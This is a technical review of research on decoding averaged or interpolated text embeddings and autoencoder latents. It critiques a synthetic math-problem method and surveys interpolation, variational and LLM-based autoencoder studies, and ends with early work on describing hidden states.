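The embedding-based method is ahead in 17 of 18 comparisons. The exception is Granite 3.1 on MATH with 1,000 problems, where random selection reached 0.357 and the embedding-based method 0.321. Some gains are small, such as those of 0.017 to 0.025 on GSM8K with 4,500 training problems. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the difference between two accuracies near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.016. Still, the gains are consistent enough to suggest a real benefit.

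That benefit doesn't show that the decoded averages were any good, because the two methods differ in several ways. The baseline teacher sees one randomly chosen problem and writes a similar one. The other teacher sees two problems from a sparse region as well as the decoded text, which is labelled a "partial example" in the prompt. Under its instructions, the new problem should "conceptually lie in the middle of the two given ...". A teacher could follow this instruction while ignoring the decoded text, and its problems might improve the student just as much.

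A simple test would be to give the teacher the same pairs without the decoded text, or with text decoded from a different pair. The paper reports no such test, and no scores for the decoded texts' coherence or similarity to their sources. The teacher's prompt also includes an instruction to turn the partial example into "a legitimate math reasoning problem", which suggests that the decoded texts were often not complete problems.

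The evidence for targeting sparse regions is better. The number of fine-tuning problems in a region correlated at 0.81 with the student's accuracy there. Unusual problems may also be harder, which could explain part of the correlation, but the finding doesn't depend on decoding.

### What a position-by-position average contains

Jayaraman and colleagues don't analyze the matrix A, but some of its properties can be worked out from the formula. One difficulty is that the average pairs words by position, whatever their role in the sentence. Here are the openings of two invented problems, with each word treated as one token:

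| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First problem | Tom | has | 3 | apples | and | buys | 4 | more |
| Second problem | A | train | travels | 60 | miles | in | 2 | hours |

Row 3 averages "3" with "travels", and row 4 averages "apples" with "60". Only row 7 combines two words of the same kind. Two versions of the same problem would match much better, but one extra word near the start would misalign every later pair.

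The rows after the end of the shorter problem contain only the longer problem's embeddings, scaled down but pointing in the same direction, so they are not really averages. The student may be able to copy this part, including the question at the end, almost word for word.

The attention weights could also shrink the embeddings and give the two texts unequal influence. The paper doesn't specify how it computes these weights, although a transformer has many attention heads, each with its own weights. If the weights of each text sum to one, as attention weights normally do, the average weight in a 50-token problem is 0.02. Averaging two problems halves each one's contribution, which leaves vectors about a hundredth of their usual length. The model's first updates could easily overwrite such short vectors. In a 150-token problem the average weight is only 0.0067, so when the two are averaged,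 the shorter problem counts three times as much at the first 50 positions, and only the longer one is present at the remaining 100. The student might then write most of the short problem followed by the end of the long one, which could look like a blend even though no single position blends the two equally.

Even without weights, averaging usually shortens vectors. If a and b both have length r and the cosine of the angle between them is c, then ‖a + b‖² = 2r² + 2r²c, and the midpoint has length

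‖(a + b)/2‖ = r √((1 + c)/2)

With a cosine of 0.9 the midpoint is 3% shorter than the originals, and with a cosine of 0 it is 29% shorter.

*Mapping the semantic void*, a blog post by mwatkins (2023), reports measurements of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Its token embeddings have a length of about 2 and lie about 1 from their average, the centroid, which is itself 1.718 from the origin. According to a follow-up post, *Mapping the semantic void II*, the tokens "radio" and "laundry" lie 1.03 and 1.07 from the centroid and their midpoint lies 0.75 from it, so their directions from the centroid are almost at right angles. Two typical tokens at right angles in this sense have a cosine of about 0.75 when measured from the origin. Their midpoint has a length of 1.87, only about 6% below normal, because the large component that all token embeddings share hides most of the change.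 However, the midpoint lies 0.71 from the centroid instead of 1, which is far outside the usual range.

The same figures suggest that a plain layer-0 average loses surprisingly little information. The midpoint lies 0.71 from each of its two source tokens, whereas a typical third token is about 1.22 away, so a search for the nearest tokens would usually find both sources. The search could mainly confuse them with the few tokens very close to the centroid, which are also about 0.71 from the midpoint. Many of these are "glitch tokens", such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", which GPT models often fail to repeat when asked.

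The average does, however, lose which token came from which text. With 50 positions, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, ways to take one token from the pair at each position. Two of these sequences are the source problems, and nearly all the rest are nonsense. A decoder with a good language prior might therefore copy one source, or start with one and switch to the other where the grammar allows it, but neither output would be a problem "between" the two.

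The guarantee for Nikolaou and colleagues' exact search doesn't apply here either, because it covers only rows less than half a margin from the correct one. Two different tokens at the same position in layer 0 are at least one margin apart, so their midpoint is at least half a margin from both.

### One artificial word in an ordinary sentence

Language models can respond coherently to some averaged embeddings. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) put a weighted average of the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" into otherwise normal sentences. They tested six models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3 and Mistral. When they asked Llama 3 whether the averaged fruit was red, the answer shifted smoothly from "yes" to "no" as the weighting moved from apples to bananas. When they asked whether it was a fruit, the answer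 stayed "yes" throughout.

Given an embedding partway between those of "apple" and "banana" and asked for the fruit's most common color, Llama 3 and some other models answered "green". Marro and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have a concept of a fruit between apples and bananas. A simpler explanation is that "green" is a reasonable second choice for both, since some apples and all unripe bananas are green. It could become the most likely answer where neither "red" nor "yellow" is very likely.

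The most relevant prompt for regeneration was "Repeat the word", followed by the averaged vector. Although the model could answer questions about the average as if it were a word, the likely answers to this prompt were all related to apples or bananas, and none was a new word for something between the two.

They also measured how smoothly the answers change, using 50 pairs of related objects and four yes-or-no questions about each pair. For each question, they moved from one object to the other in 40 steps and divided the steepest slope by the total change. A straight line would score 1, and a jump within a single step about 40. The average was 6.2, so the change is continuous but tends to be concentrated in a small part of the path. In 21% of cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" at some point went at least 0.05 outside the range between its endpoint values.

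The conditions were favorable because the objects in each pair had something in common, the rest of the sentence was ordinary text, and the researchers excluded pairs whose objects had different numbers of tokens. This exclusion removed 41% of the cases and avoided the misalignment that affects most pairs of mathematics problems.

In another experiment, Marro and colleagues gave each token a "duration", which multiplies its contribution inside the attention calculation, and moved the token positions closer together to match. They then asked Llama 3 how many fruits appear in "apple apple apple apple". As they shortened the durations, the model's preferred answer changed from 4 to 3, 2 and finally 1. The IBM method instead multiplies the embedding itself by the attention weight. Layer normalization removes most of this change before the first attention layer, so a token with half the weight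 doesn't count half as much.

### Gradual and sudden changes

Averages of less similar texts behave differently. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, ran a model on one prompt and replaced the hidden state at the last position after the first layer. The replacement was a point on the line from the original state a to the state b of another prompt. They then measured how far the final output moved:

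d(α) = ‖F(a) − F(a + α(b − a))‖

F gives the last layer's state at the last position, and α runs from 0 to 1 in small steps.

When two prompts were similar, such as a pair that differed only in ending with "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost in proportion to α. When the prompts called for different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output hardly changed at first as α increased, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the parts where the output hardly changed stable regions.

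They repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models and became steeper during training, while untrained models showed an almost straight line. In one model they also replaced the state after layer 7, and the jump was smoother but still clear. Llama and several other models behaved similarly, but Gemma did not.

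Janiak and colleagues argue that points between two hidden states stay close to the usual length because the space has so many dimensions, but the midpoint formula doesn't support this explanation. In such a space, two random vectors are nearly at right angles, so their midpoint is 29% shorter than they are. A midpoint stays close to the usual length only when the two vectors share a large component, as GPT-J's token embeddings do.

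If stable regions also determine what gets copied, the exact midpoint between two unlike texts may lie near the jump between regions, where a small difference in wording or length decides the result. A point closer to one source would give more reliable output, but probably just that source's text.

For *Mapping the semantic void II*, mwatkins took ten tokens and asked GPT-J to define points along the line between each pair. Between "radio" and "laundry", GPT-J gave definitions of broadcasting for the first half of the line. Just past the middle, it gave "a place where people go to buy or sell things", followed by "a place where clothes are washed". For most pairs, the topic changed abruptly about halfway along the line. Sometimes a definition that fit neither word appeared where the topic changed, such as "a person who is not a member of a particular group" between "purple" and "radio".

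A few points did produce a blend. One between "Laos" and "trumpet" produced a description of a trumpet-like instrument "used in the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia", and one between "purple" and "trumpet" produced a description of a large flower with a red or purple, trumpet-shaped corolla. The IBM method needs coherent texts like these that draw on both sources, but they were rare, and each came from a single artificial vector in an otherwise normal prompt.

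The hard borders may be compatible with the smooth changes that Marro and colleagues found, because GPT-J always wrote the most likely next token in this experiment. If the probability of one definition falls smoothly from 60% to 40% while another rises from 40% to 60%, the text changes all at once when they cross. The choice of words also matters, since "apples" and "bananas" are much more alike than "radio" and "laundry".

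### Far from every token but still readable

Many of these points are off-manifold, meaning they lie far from the region that real texts occupy, but that alone doesn't determine whether the output makes sense. In one test, mwatkins moved the embedding of "broccoli" directly away from the centroid. GPT-J still described a vegetable at a distance of 145, although nearly all token embeddings lie between 0.9 and 1.1 from the centroid. Moving the embedding toward the centroid distorted the meaning more. At a distance of 0.51, GPT-J defined it as "a person who is a member of the British Royal Family".

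In *Mapping the semantic void*, GPT-J was given random points at a distance of 1 from the centroid, which is as far from it as real tokens are. It mostly defined them as a person who is a member of a group, or something equally vague. These points were less readable than the "broccoli" vector at more than a hundred times its normal distance. A vector's direction evidently matters more than its distance from real tokens, at least within wide limits.

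The vague definitions are fluent, but they probably contain little information about the vector. GPT-3 gave very similar answers when mwatkins asked it to define certain glitch tokens, which are real tokens that appeared rarely in training. The prompt probably produces answers like "A person who is not a member of a particular group" when the model can't identify the word to define.

An artificial vector can also produce a long and exact text. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one adjustable vector before a text and, with the language model frozen, used gradients to change the vector until the model predicted the text correctly. This took up to 5,000 steps and, for larger models and longer texts, 10 to 20 minutes. From a single vector, Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce texts of up to 1,568 tokens and random word sequences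 of up to 792. The result for random words shows that the text came largely from the vector rather than from the model's knowledge of English.

These maximum lengths are for texts in which the model predicted more than 99% of tokens correctly when given the correct preceding tokens. A 1,568-token text could therefore contain up to 15 errors, or more if the model continued from its own output. The vector's capacity is still large. It increased the number of correct predictions by about 1,094 on average, and its 4,096 16-bit numbers could in theory encode about 3,860 tokens.

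The researchers started with the text and searched for a vector that would produce it, so this isn't inversion in the usual sense. The result still shows that a frozen model can write a specific, coherent text from an input that matches no token.

Averaging these vectors can cause errors even when they stand for the same text. Kuratov and colleagues found many different vectors for each of a set of 64-token texts by starting the search from different random points. Two vectors for the same text were often no more similar than vectors for different texts. Each vector reproduced its text perfectly, but in every case they examined, some points on the line between two vectors for the same text gave errors.

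A single vector's success depends mostly on whether the model's layers respond usefully to its direction. They do for a token embedding that has moved outward and for a vector that an optimizer has fitted to the model, but rarely for a random direction. An average is most likely to work if its sources are similar, matching words share a position, and the surrounding text makes its role clear. Two unrelated mathematics problems usually meet none of these conditions, since nearly every position holds an average of two unrelated words.

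The student may still write fluent text from such an average, because the prompt presents the input as a description of a problem and the student was trained on about 400,000 mathematics problems. Coherence alone is therefore weak evidence that the decoding worked. However, none of the models in these experiments was trained to decode midpoints, and training a representation for that purpose can give better results.

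### Asking for an intermediate text in words

A simpler way to get a text between two others is to show both to a language model and ask it to write one. *SAVE-TAG* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks of labeled texts, such as papers linked by citations, in which some labels are rare. It takes two texts that have the same rare label and similar embeddings, and asks a language model to write a new text with that label. A separate encoder then turns the new text into a vector for training a classifier.

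They contrast this with averaging the two embeddings. One of their theorems states that if the region of a class's embeddings is not convex, some averages of two points in it fall outside it. This follows from the definition of convexity, and it applies to almost any real collection because they define the region as the set of embeddings of the class's actual texts. The theorem doesn't show how much harm the averages do. In their plot of one citation network, most averages stayed within the class boundaries, while many of the language model's texts fell outside them.

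By another theorem, a generated text falls in the right region with probability at least 1 − (δ + ε), where δ is the share of the class's real texts that would fall outside the region and ε measures how far the language model's output differs from real texts of the class. The result therefore assumes that the model is good at writing such texts. The theorem also covers only the class label, so a text could satisfy it without resembling either source.

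Wang and colleagues report that their full method consistently led to better classification than averaging embeddings. Part of the improvement may come from a filter that connects a new text to the network only if a trained function scores the match highly, so poor texts tend to stay isolated.

Verbal interpolation always produces an actual text, so encoding its output gives an embedding inside the reachable set. However, it doesn't give exact control over where that embedding falls. An instruction to write something halfway between two problems may produce a text whose embedding is close to one of them or far from both.

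It is easy to measure where the new text lands, though. If a and b are the pooled embeddings of the two sources and e is that of the new text, its position along the line between them is

α = (e − a) · (b − a) / ‖b − a‖²

If α is 0.5, e is level with the midpoint of a and b, and the length of e − a − α(b − a) is its distance from the line through them. For the IBM task, the teacher could write several problems from the same two sources, and the researchers could keep those whose embeddings fall in the sparse region. They would not need to decode averaged vectors, because the teacher's prompt already asks for a problem midway between the two sources.

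## Training a representation so that points between texts decode well

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns a text into a latent, which is one vector or a short sequence of vectors, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the text from the latent alone. Inverters such as Vec2Text must work with whatever vectors a frozen encoder produces, whereas the developers of an autoencoder can influence where the encoder places each text, so they can try to make the points between texts decode into readable text.

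### Fidelity, compression and smoothness

A latent has fidelity if the decoder returns the original words, and is compressed if it is much smaller than the full embedding sequence. The latent space is smooth if points near or between the latents of real texts also decode to acceptable text, and if a small move changes the text only slightly.

A formula from information theory shows why these aims compete. Suppose the decoder must return the right text even after random noise has moved the latent, and the noise has r times the standard deviation of the latent's own numbers. Each number can then carry at most

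½ log₂(1 + 1/r²)

bits. If the noise is as large as the latent's own variation, this is half a bit, so a latent of 32 numbers can carry 16 bits. Picking a single word from a vocabulary of 10,000 already takes 13.3 bits. With a tenth of the noise, the same latent could carry about 107 bits, or eight words. Exact recovery of long texts therefore requires either a larger latent or less tolerance for displacement.

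Training an autoencoder to copy text accurately does not by itself make the points between texts decode well. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) trained an ordinary autoencoder and used it to encode "i went to the store to buy some groceries" and "horses are my favorite animal". They then decoded several points between the two, and the results included "horses are to buy any groceries" and "horses the favorite any animal".

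*Educating Text Autoencoders* (Shen, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) offers a theoretical explanation. It assumes that the encoder can compute any mapping from texts to latents, and that the decoder's log-probabilities change only at a limited rate as the latent moves. Under these assumptions, the best possible reconstruction score for a fixed set of latent positions is the same however the texts are assigned to them. The objective takes no account of similarity between texts, so placing similar sentences near each other does not improve the score. In a small experiment with 500 strings of zeros and ones from five clusters, an autoencoder reconstructed every string perfectly but mixed the clusters together in the latent space. On restaurant reviews, an ordinary autoencoder did place some similar sentences together, so the disorder that the theorem permits does not always occur.

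### What the variational objective does to the gaps

Bowman and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, in which the encoder gives each text x a small cloud of positions instead of a single point. For every coordinate of the latent z it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random point from the resulting normal distribution q(z|x). Training maximizes

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

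The first term is the average log-probability of the correct text. In the second, p(z) is the prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, and the KL divergence measures how far the text's cloud differs from it. For one coordinate it equals

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The KL term is 8.6 for a text at μ = 3 with σ = 0.01, but 0.8 for one at μ = 1 with σ = 0.5. Minimizing it therefore pulls texts toward the center and keeps their clouds from shrinking to points.

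Suppose two texts lie at −1 and 1. If σ is 0.01, their midpoint is 100 standard deviations from either, and the decoder never trains on it. If σ is 0.5, the midpoint is two standard deviations from both, so samples from both texts land near it, and the decoder learns to give each text about half the probability there. This adds little to the reconstruction loss if the texts share most of their words and a lot if they share none, so training favors overlap between similar texts. But training doesn't require the midpoint to decode to a text with an intermediate meaning.

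All the sentences along the variational model's printed paths were grammatical. One path began with "i want to talk to you", passed through "i want to be with you", and ended with a sentence about a woman who did not want to be with a man. Comparing these paths with the ordinary autoencoder's "horses" path isn't quite fair, because they joined random points from the prior rather than two encoded sentences. The variational model also reproduced its input poorly. It turned "we looked out at the setting sun" into "they were laughing at the same time", which has the same number of words but little of the meaning.

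### When the decoder ignores the latent

The KL term falls to zero if the encoder gives every text the same cloud, the prior. The latent then contains nothing about the text, a failure called posterior collapse. A strong decoder can predict text without the latent because during training it receives the correct previous words, which already help it predict the next one. The latent, meanwhile, is at first little more than noise. Once the decoder has learned to ignore it, the encoder gets almost no signal about how to make it useful.

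Bowman and colleagues tried two ways to keep the decoder from ignoring the latent. They raised the weight of the KL term gradually from zero during training, and they hid some of the previous words from the decoder. On a standard collection of news text, the KL term made up only 2 of a total loss of 101 per sentence when the decoder saw all previous words. When it saw none, the KL term made up 15 of 125, so the latent carried more information, but the decoder wrote ungrammatical sentences.

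Li, He and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Effective Fix for Deep Latent Variable Modeling of Text*, first trained the encoder as part of an ordinary autoencoder. They then reset the decoder and switched to the variational objective, raising the KL weight over ten epochs and removing the reward for reducing a coordinate's KL below a threshold. Pretraining alone did not prevent collapse. When they combined it with the modified KL term, all 32 latent coordinates varied with the text, compared with none in the standard model. The combined method also predicted news text slightly better than a language model without a latent.

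The latent still held very little information. The KL term is an upper limit on the average information the latent carries, and in one of the best runs it was 10.95 nats (about 16 bits), roughly enough for one word. On short descriptions of everyday scenes, copying scored 8.6 BLEU, compared with 60.8 for the ordinary autoencoder.

One of the variational model's interpolations runs from "a man with a cane is walking down the street" through "a man in a blue shirt is eating food" and "people are eating food" to "people are outside in a city". The ordinary autoencoder produced lines such as "girls riding their cellphones and other people sit near papers". Again the endpoints were random points from the prior. An ordinary autoencoder isn't trained to place text there, and even its endpoints decoded badly. The example shows that the variational model fills the region around the prior, but not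 that it handles the space between two given texts better.

### Empty regions and damaged inputs

The variational objective doesn't remove every gap. In *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision*, Xu, Cheung and Cao (2019) trained a variational autoencoder on restaurant reviews and found one coordinate that predicted a review's sentiment with about 75% accuracy. Changing this coordinate slightly did not reverse the sentiment, but setting it to its extreme value turned a complaint about a pizza without toppings into praise for the service and food "in charlotte".

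To find out why, they estimated how densely the training texts filled the space around each changed latent. The density fell as the size of the change grew. They also checked whether the densely filled region was connected, and found that it was a single piece for a model trained on images but many separate pieces for text. A straight line between the latents of two texts can therefore easily pass through regions where the decoder has not been trained.

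Their solution was to restrict part of the latent to weighted averages of a few learned reference vectors:

μ = p₁e₁ + … + p_K e_K

The weights pᵢ are positive and sum to one, so the average of two permitted positions is also permitted. An extra training term encourages the texts to fill the permitted region. The pizza complaint then became "the pizza is full of spicy and it 's delicious", which is still about the pizza. The rest of the latent, which stores details of wording, has no such restriction.

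Shen and colleagues instead deleted each input word with a probability of 0.3 and trained the autoencoder to restore the original text. After deletions, "the food was great" and "the food was cold" can both become "the food was". The encoder gives that fragment one latent, and the decoder must assign a good probability to both originals from that latent, which is easier if the latents of all three texts lie close together. At best, this training roughly doubled the share of similar sentences that were also neighbors in the latent space.

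Long moves in the latent space remained a problem. Shen and colleagues took the difference between the average latents of positive and negative reviews and added it to the latents of individual sentences. Adding it once changed the sentiment of 36.2% of the sentences, with a BLEU score of 40.9 against the originals. Adding it twice changed 91.8%, but BLEU fell to 7.3, so most of the original wording was gone.

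Another option is to leave the space as it is and control where the new vectors go. Mai, Pappas and colleagues (2020), in *Plug and Play Autoencoders for Conditional Text Generation*, froze an autoencoder and trained a small network Φ to move a sentence's latent z to that of, say, a simpler version. A second network, the discriminator, learned to estimate the probability disc(v) that a vector v came from the encoder and not from Φ. The training loss for Φ includes

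L_adv = −log disc(Φ(z))

which is small when the discriminator takes the moved vector for a real one. This keeps the output in the region where the decoder was trained. By itself, the term would accept the latent of any real sentence, so a separate term has to keep the output close to the right one. The weight of the adversarial term had a large effect on the results.

### Fluent paths without a smooth space

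Fluent sentences along a path between two texts don't prove that training has made the space smooth. *Discovering Useful Sentence Representations from Large Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani and Suresh, 2020) uses a frozen GPT-2 as the decoder and has no encoder. For each sentence, it uses gradients to find one vector of 768 numbers that makes GPT-2 write that sentence. The vector is added in three places: to the token embeddings, at every layer, and before the output. The average BLEU score was 98.4 for sentences of up to 100 words. Adding the vector only to the embeddings gave 44.6 in a smaller test.

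They then decoded points between pairs of these vectors. GPT-2 wrote "It's a long and a sad story" and "It's a long-running civil war" for points between "Mine is a long and a sad tale!" and a sentence about an old civil war cemetery. The second output combines words from both sentences. Other pairs gave worse results, and one produced a sentence that repeated "B-B-B" 24 times.

Nothing in this procedure encouraged smoothness, so GPT-2's knowledge of English must have supplied much of the fluency. Kuratov and colleagues also fitted vectors to a frozen model, and found that points between two vectors for the same text decoded with errors. But they required exact reproduction, which is a stricter test than fluency.

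### Training on noisy vectors

A decoder's tolerance for inexact vectors matters most when another model produces those vectors. Meta's Large Concept Model, for example, writes text by predicting the embedding of each next sentence in SONAR, Meta's sentence encoder and decoder. Its predictions are never exact, so the decoder constantly receives vectors that are not the embedding of any sentence.

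The model's developers measured how fragile SONAR embeddings are, using 50 million pieces of text. They mixed each normalized embedding x with random noise ε,

√(1 − α) x + √α ε

for nine values of α from 0.1 to 0.9, and compared the decoded text with the original. Exact wording suffered sooner than meaning, and long sentences suffered more than short ones. The most fragile 5% typically came from hyperlinks, references, identification numbers and similar entries. Even α = 0.1 adds noise a third as large as the remaining signal, so these averages cover fairly large displacements.

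Fine-tuning the decoder on noisy embeddings slowed the decline. It also raised the BLEU score for clean embeddings of web text from 75.7 to 87.5, although some of that gain probably came from the additional training on English.

*SONAR-LLM* (Dragunov, Rahmatullaev et al., 2025) instead changes how the predictor is trained. Its model also predicts SONAR embeddings, but is trained with the next-token loss computed on the frozen decoder's output. This loss penalizes displacements that change the decoded words, whereas a distance-based loss penalizes all displacements of the same length equally.

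*Compressed and Smooth Latent Space for Text Diffusion Modeling* (Meshchaninov, Chimbulatov and colleagues, 2025) shows that a latent space can reconstruct text accurately and still be brittle. Its system, COSMOS, compresses the hidden states of a frozen BERT encoder. When trained only for reconstruction, it could restore all 512 tokens of a text from 16 vectors. But a diffusion model, which turns random noise into latents step by step, could not produce latents in this space that decoded well.

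They made three changes to the training. First, they trained the decoder to restore BERT's hidden states as well as the tokens. Second, they corrupted the hidden states that the encoder received, either by setting 30% of the vectors to zero or by adding about as much noise as signal. Third, they set random features of the latent to zero, which encourages the encoder to store the same information in several places. The decoder could then restore texts almost perfectly even with noise of standard deviation 1 added to the latent. If they added this noise after their usual normalization, it was about as large as the latent's own spread.

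They also took 1,000 pairs of texts, averaged each pair's latents in varying proportions, added noise, removed it with the diffusion model, and decoded the result. Perplexity under GPT-2 rose for both versions as the mix approached equal proportions, but much faster without the three changes. But low perplexity only indicates predictable text, so a bland sentence unrelated to either source would also score well.

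Meshchaninov and colleagues decoded a latent from the diffusion model, encoded the resulting text, and got a different latent. The mean squared difference between the two latents was 0.721 with reconstruction training alone and fell with each change.

### LLMAE: 256 vectors from the middle of a language model

Pathak, Jain and Berg (2026), in *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders*, use one small language model as both encoder and decoder. Their system, LLMAE, places three things in a row: the text, 256 learned placeholder vectors, and a copy of the text for the model to reproduce. An attention mask divides the network at a middle layer D:

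1. Up to layer D, the placeholders attend to the text and collect information from it.
2. Their 256 hidden states after layer D are the latent.
3. In the later layers, the output positions attend to the latent and to the tokens already written, but never to the original text.

To decode a stored latent, the program inserts it directly after layer D. This avoids the mismatch from feeding middle-layer vectors into layer 0.

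Pathak and colleagues trained small LoRA adapters on 1.4 million texts, mainly with the next-token loss on the copied text. A second loss term keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original language model, and a third pushes each coordinate of the latent toward a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A small network called the codec also adjusts the latent. It helps most with Gemma, where a few coordinates were otherwise far larger than the rest.

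These are the shares of documents of up to 1,024 tokens that LLMAE reproduced without a single error:

| Test documents | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemma-3-270M |
|---|---|---|
| News | 97.4% | 70.6% |
| Web pages | 93.2% | 67.4% |
| Texts written by GPT-4o | 82.4% | 68.8% |

When Gemma got a document wrong, its output typically differed from the original in only two or three words (the median). ICAE, an earlier system that compresses a text into input vectors for a frozen model with about 7 billion parameters, reproduced 13.4% of the news documents. COSMOS reproduced only 6.0% of news texts of up to 512 tokens, largely because its output puts spaces around punctuation inside words, as in "op - ed".

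LLMAE achieves this accuracy with a large latent. The latent has a quarter as many vectors as the longest texts have tokens, but with Qwen that is still 256 × 896 = 229,376 numbers. Before the extra loss terms and the codec were added, Qwen reproduced 92.8% of news documents with 256 vectors, but only 34.4% with 128 and none with 64.

Sixty-four vectors can hold most of the text, so the failure at 64 came from training directly at that size. Pathak and colleagues froze the 256-vector version and trained a separate network to compress its latents into 64 vectors and expand them again. This reproduced 34.2% of documents without an error, with a BLEU score of 97.8.

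The position of the latent mattered even more. The same version of the system gave these results at different depths:

| Gemma (18 layers) | Exact copies | Qwen (24 layers) | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 0.0% | Layer 3 | 0.0% |
| Layer 5 | 14.8% | Layer 7 | 13.6% |
| Layer 8 | 15.0% | Layer 11 | 90.4% |
| Layer 11 | 53.6% | Layer 15 | 92.8% |
| Layer 14 | 0.0% | Layer 19 | 9.4% |

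Both models perform best with the latent about two-thirds of the way up. Pathak and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that middle layers contain the most accessible information. But moving the latent also changes how many layers are available to encode and decode the text. In Gemma, counting from layer 0, a latent at layer 2 leaves three layers for encoding and one at layer 14 leaves three for decoding, and both placements failed completely. The best position may simply be the one that best divides the layers between encoding and decoding. Both models were also fine-tuned for this task, so the result doesn't show where an ordinary language model stores its input.

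Next-token loss can be a misleading measure of copying because it is calculated as if every earlier word were right. When Pathak and colleagues enlarged Gemma's LoRA additions from rank 8 to rank 16, the loss on new texts fell from 0.083 to 0.012, but exact copies also fell, from 30.6% to 0.4%.

### Noise relative to the latent's own spread

LLMAE also uses a KL divergence to standardize its coordinates. Unlike the KL term in a variational autoencoder, this one controls how each coordinate varies across a batch of texts and leaves every text as a single point, so it doesn't fill the gaps between them. Only a little noise added during training, with a standard deviation of 0.1, fills those gaps directly.

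Pathak and colleagues tested much larger noise and measured how similar the words decoded with noise were to those decoded without it. The last two columns give the latent's spread, first as the standard deviation of all its numbers pooled, then as an estimate for a typical coordinate.

| Version | Noise 1.0 | Noise 1.5 | Noise 2.0 | Pooled spread | Typical coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, next-token loss only | 100% | 99.8% | 97.3% | 2.21 | 0.64 |
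| Qwen, full training | 99.9% | 85.3% | 26.3% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Gemma, full training | 99.5% | 94.3% | 57.3% | 5.08 | 2.0 |

Full training shrank Qwen's latent, so a noise level of 2.0 is 0.9 times the pooled spread in the first row and 2.1 times in the second. The fully trained version seems much more fragile at that noise level, but it is slightly ahead when the noise roughly equals the pooled spread, with 99.9% against 97.3%.

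The pooled spread is also an imperfect measure, because it includes constant differences between coordinates, which carry no information about the text. The last column therefore estimates the typical spread of a single coordinate across texts, using the paper's KL values. Each KL value is the average of ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) over all coordinates, where μ and σ are now one coordinate's mean and standard deviation across texts. The pooled figures give the average of μ² + σ², so we can solve for the average of ln σ² and get a typical σ from it. Noise of 2.0 is 3.1 times this σ in the first row and 2.3 times in the second, so the version with the simpler training looks more tolerant after all. Which version is more tolerant in practice depends on which coordinates the decoder relies on, and these averages don't show that. Gemma's latent is less tolerant than Qwen's by either measure.

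LLMAE can reconstruct text accurately and tolerate noise as large as the signal because it compresses the text so little. By the formula for noisy latents, each number still carries up to half a bit at that noise level, which adds up to as much as about 115,000 bits for Qwen. Encoding even 1,024 random tokens from Qwen's vocabulary takes only about 18,000 bits.

In a separate test on Gemma, BLEU fell from 99.5 to 92.7 at a noise level of 0.5, which is hard to reconcile with the 99.5% similarity at twice that noise level.

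### What lies halfway between two texts

Pathak and colleagues also averaged the latents of two texts and decoded the midpoint. One text described a tired tabby cat on a windowsill, with a cup of tea beside an open novel. The other was the same sentence with a golden retriever, coffee and a newspaper instead. The midpoint decoded to "A tired golden cat", with a cup of coffee and a novel.

This is coherent, but it combines wording from the two texts rather than averaging their meanings. The decoder keeps the words they share and, where they differ, takes a word or phrase from one of them. When these choices depend on each other, the result is incoherent. For a point between texts about a violinist and a magician on stage, the decoder wrote "released a slow melody while confetti while the audience complete silence surprise". For a point between arguments for and against bike lanes, it wrote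 that "safer roads slow emergency injuries".

In five of the six printed pairs, the two texts have nearly the same sentence structure, so matching words appear in similar positions. The sixth pair, a legal memorandum and a fairy tale, produced alternating fragments of both. The paper reports no scores for a larger sample, so the examples don't show how often each kind of midpoint occurs.

High fidelity may be part of the reason that points between texts decode poorly. A latent that reproduces a document word for word must distinguish "tea" from "coffee", and nothing in the training encourages a point between them to decode as a third drink. The variational models of Bowman and Li produced better sentences from points between texts, but their latents held so little of the wording that the decoder supplied most of it.

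Latents that were not encoded from text can still decode well if a trained model generates them. Pathak and colleagues trained a diffusion model to produce LLMAE latents from images, and the Gemma decoder turned them into detailed captions. An AI judge rated 87.5% of these informative, although many contained errors. When the decoder wrote five captions from the same latent with random word choice, they differed in 1.6% of their words on average, compared with 83% for captions from five different latents for the same image. The latent therefore determined nearly all of the wording. The diffusion model had learned from the latents of real captions where points that decode well lie, whereas points on a straight line between two texts are chosen without that information.

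## Descriptions instead of reconstructions

Autoencoders and inverters are supposed to return a text to compare with an original. Interpretability researchers often want a hidden state to yield an account of what the model is doing instead. Suppose a model has read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and must write a second line that rhymes. A perfect reconstruction from the last hidden state would be the line it read, while a description might be "the model expects to end the next line with 'rabbit'".

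A reader can't check that description against the input, because the input doesn't contain the word "rabbit". Re-encoding doesn't help with descriptions either. Other claims, such as "the text is a rhyming couplet", are easy to check against the input, but a reader can't tell from the wording alone which claims can be checked.

SelfIE and Patchscopes produce descriptions by prompting alone, but untrained models often misread the vectors. Later methods train a verbalizer for the task.

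### Questions with known answers

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about hidden states. The main difficulty is finding correct answers to train on, since nobody knows in general what a hidden state contains. The paper used conversations in which the assistant follows a known instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, so a question like "What is the assistant's tone?" has a known answer.

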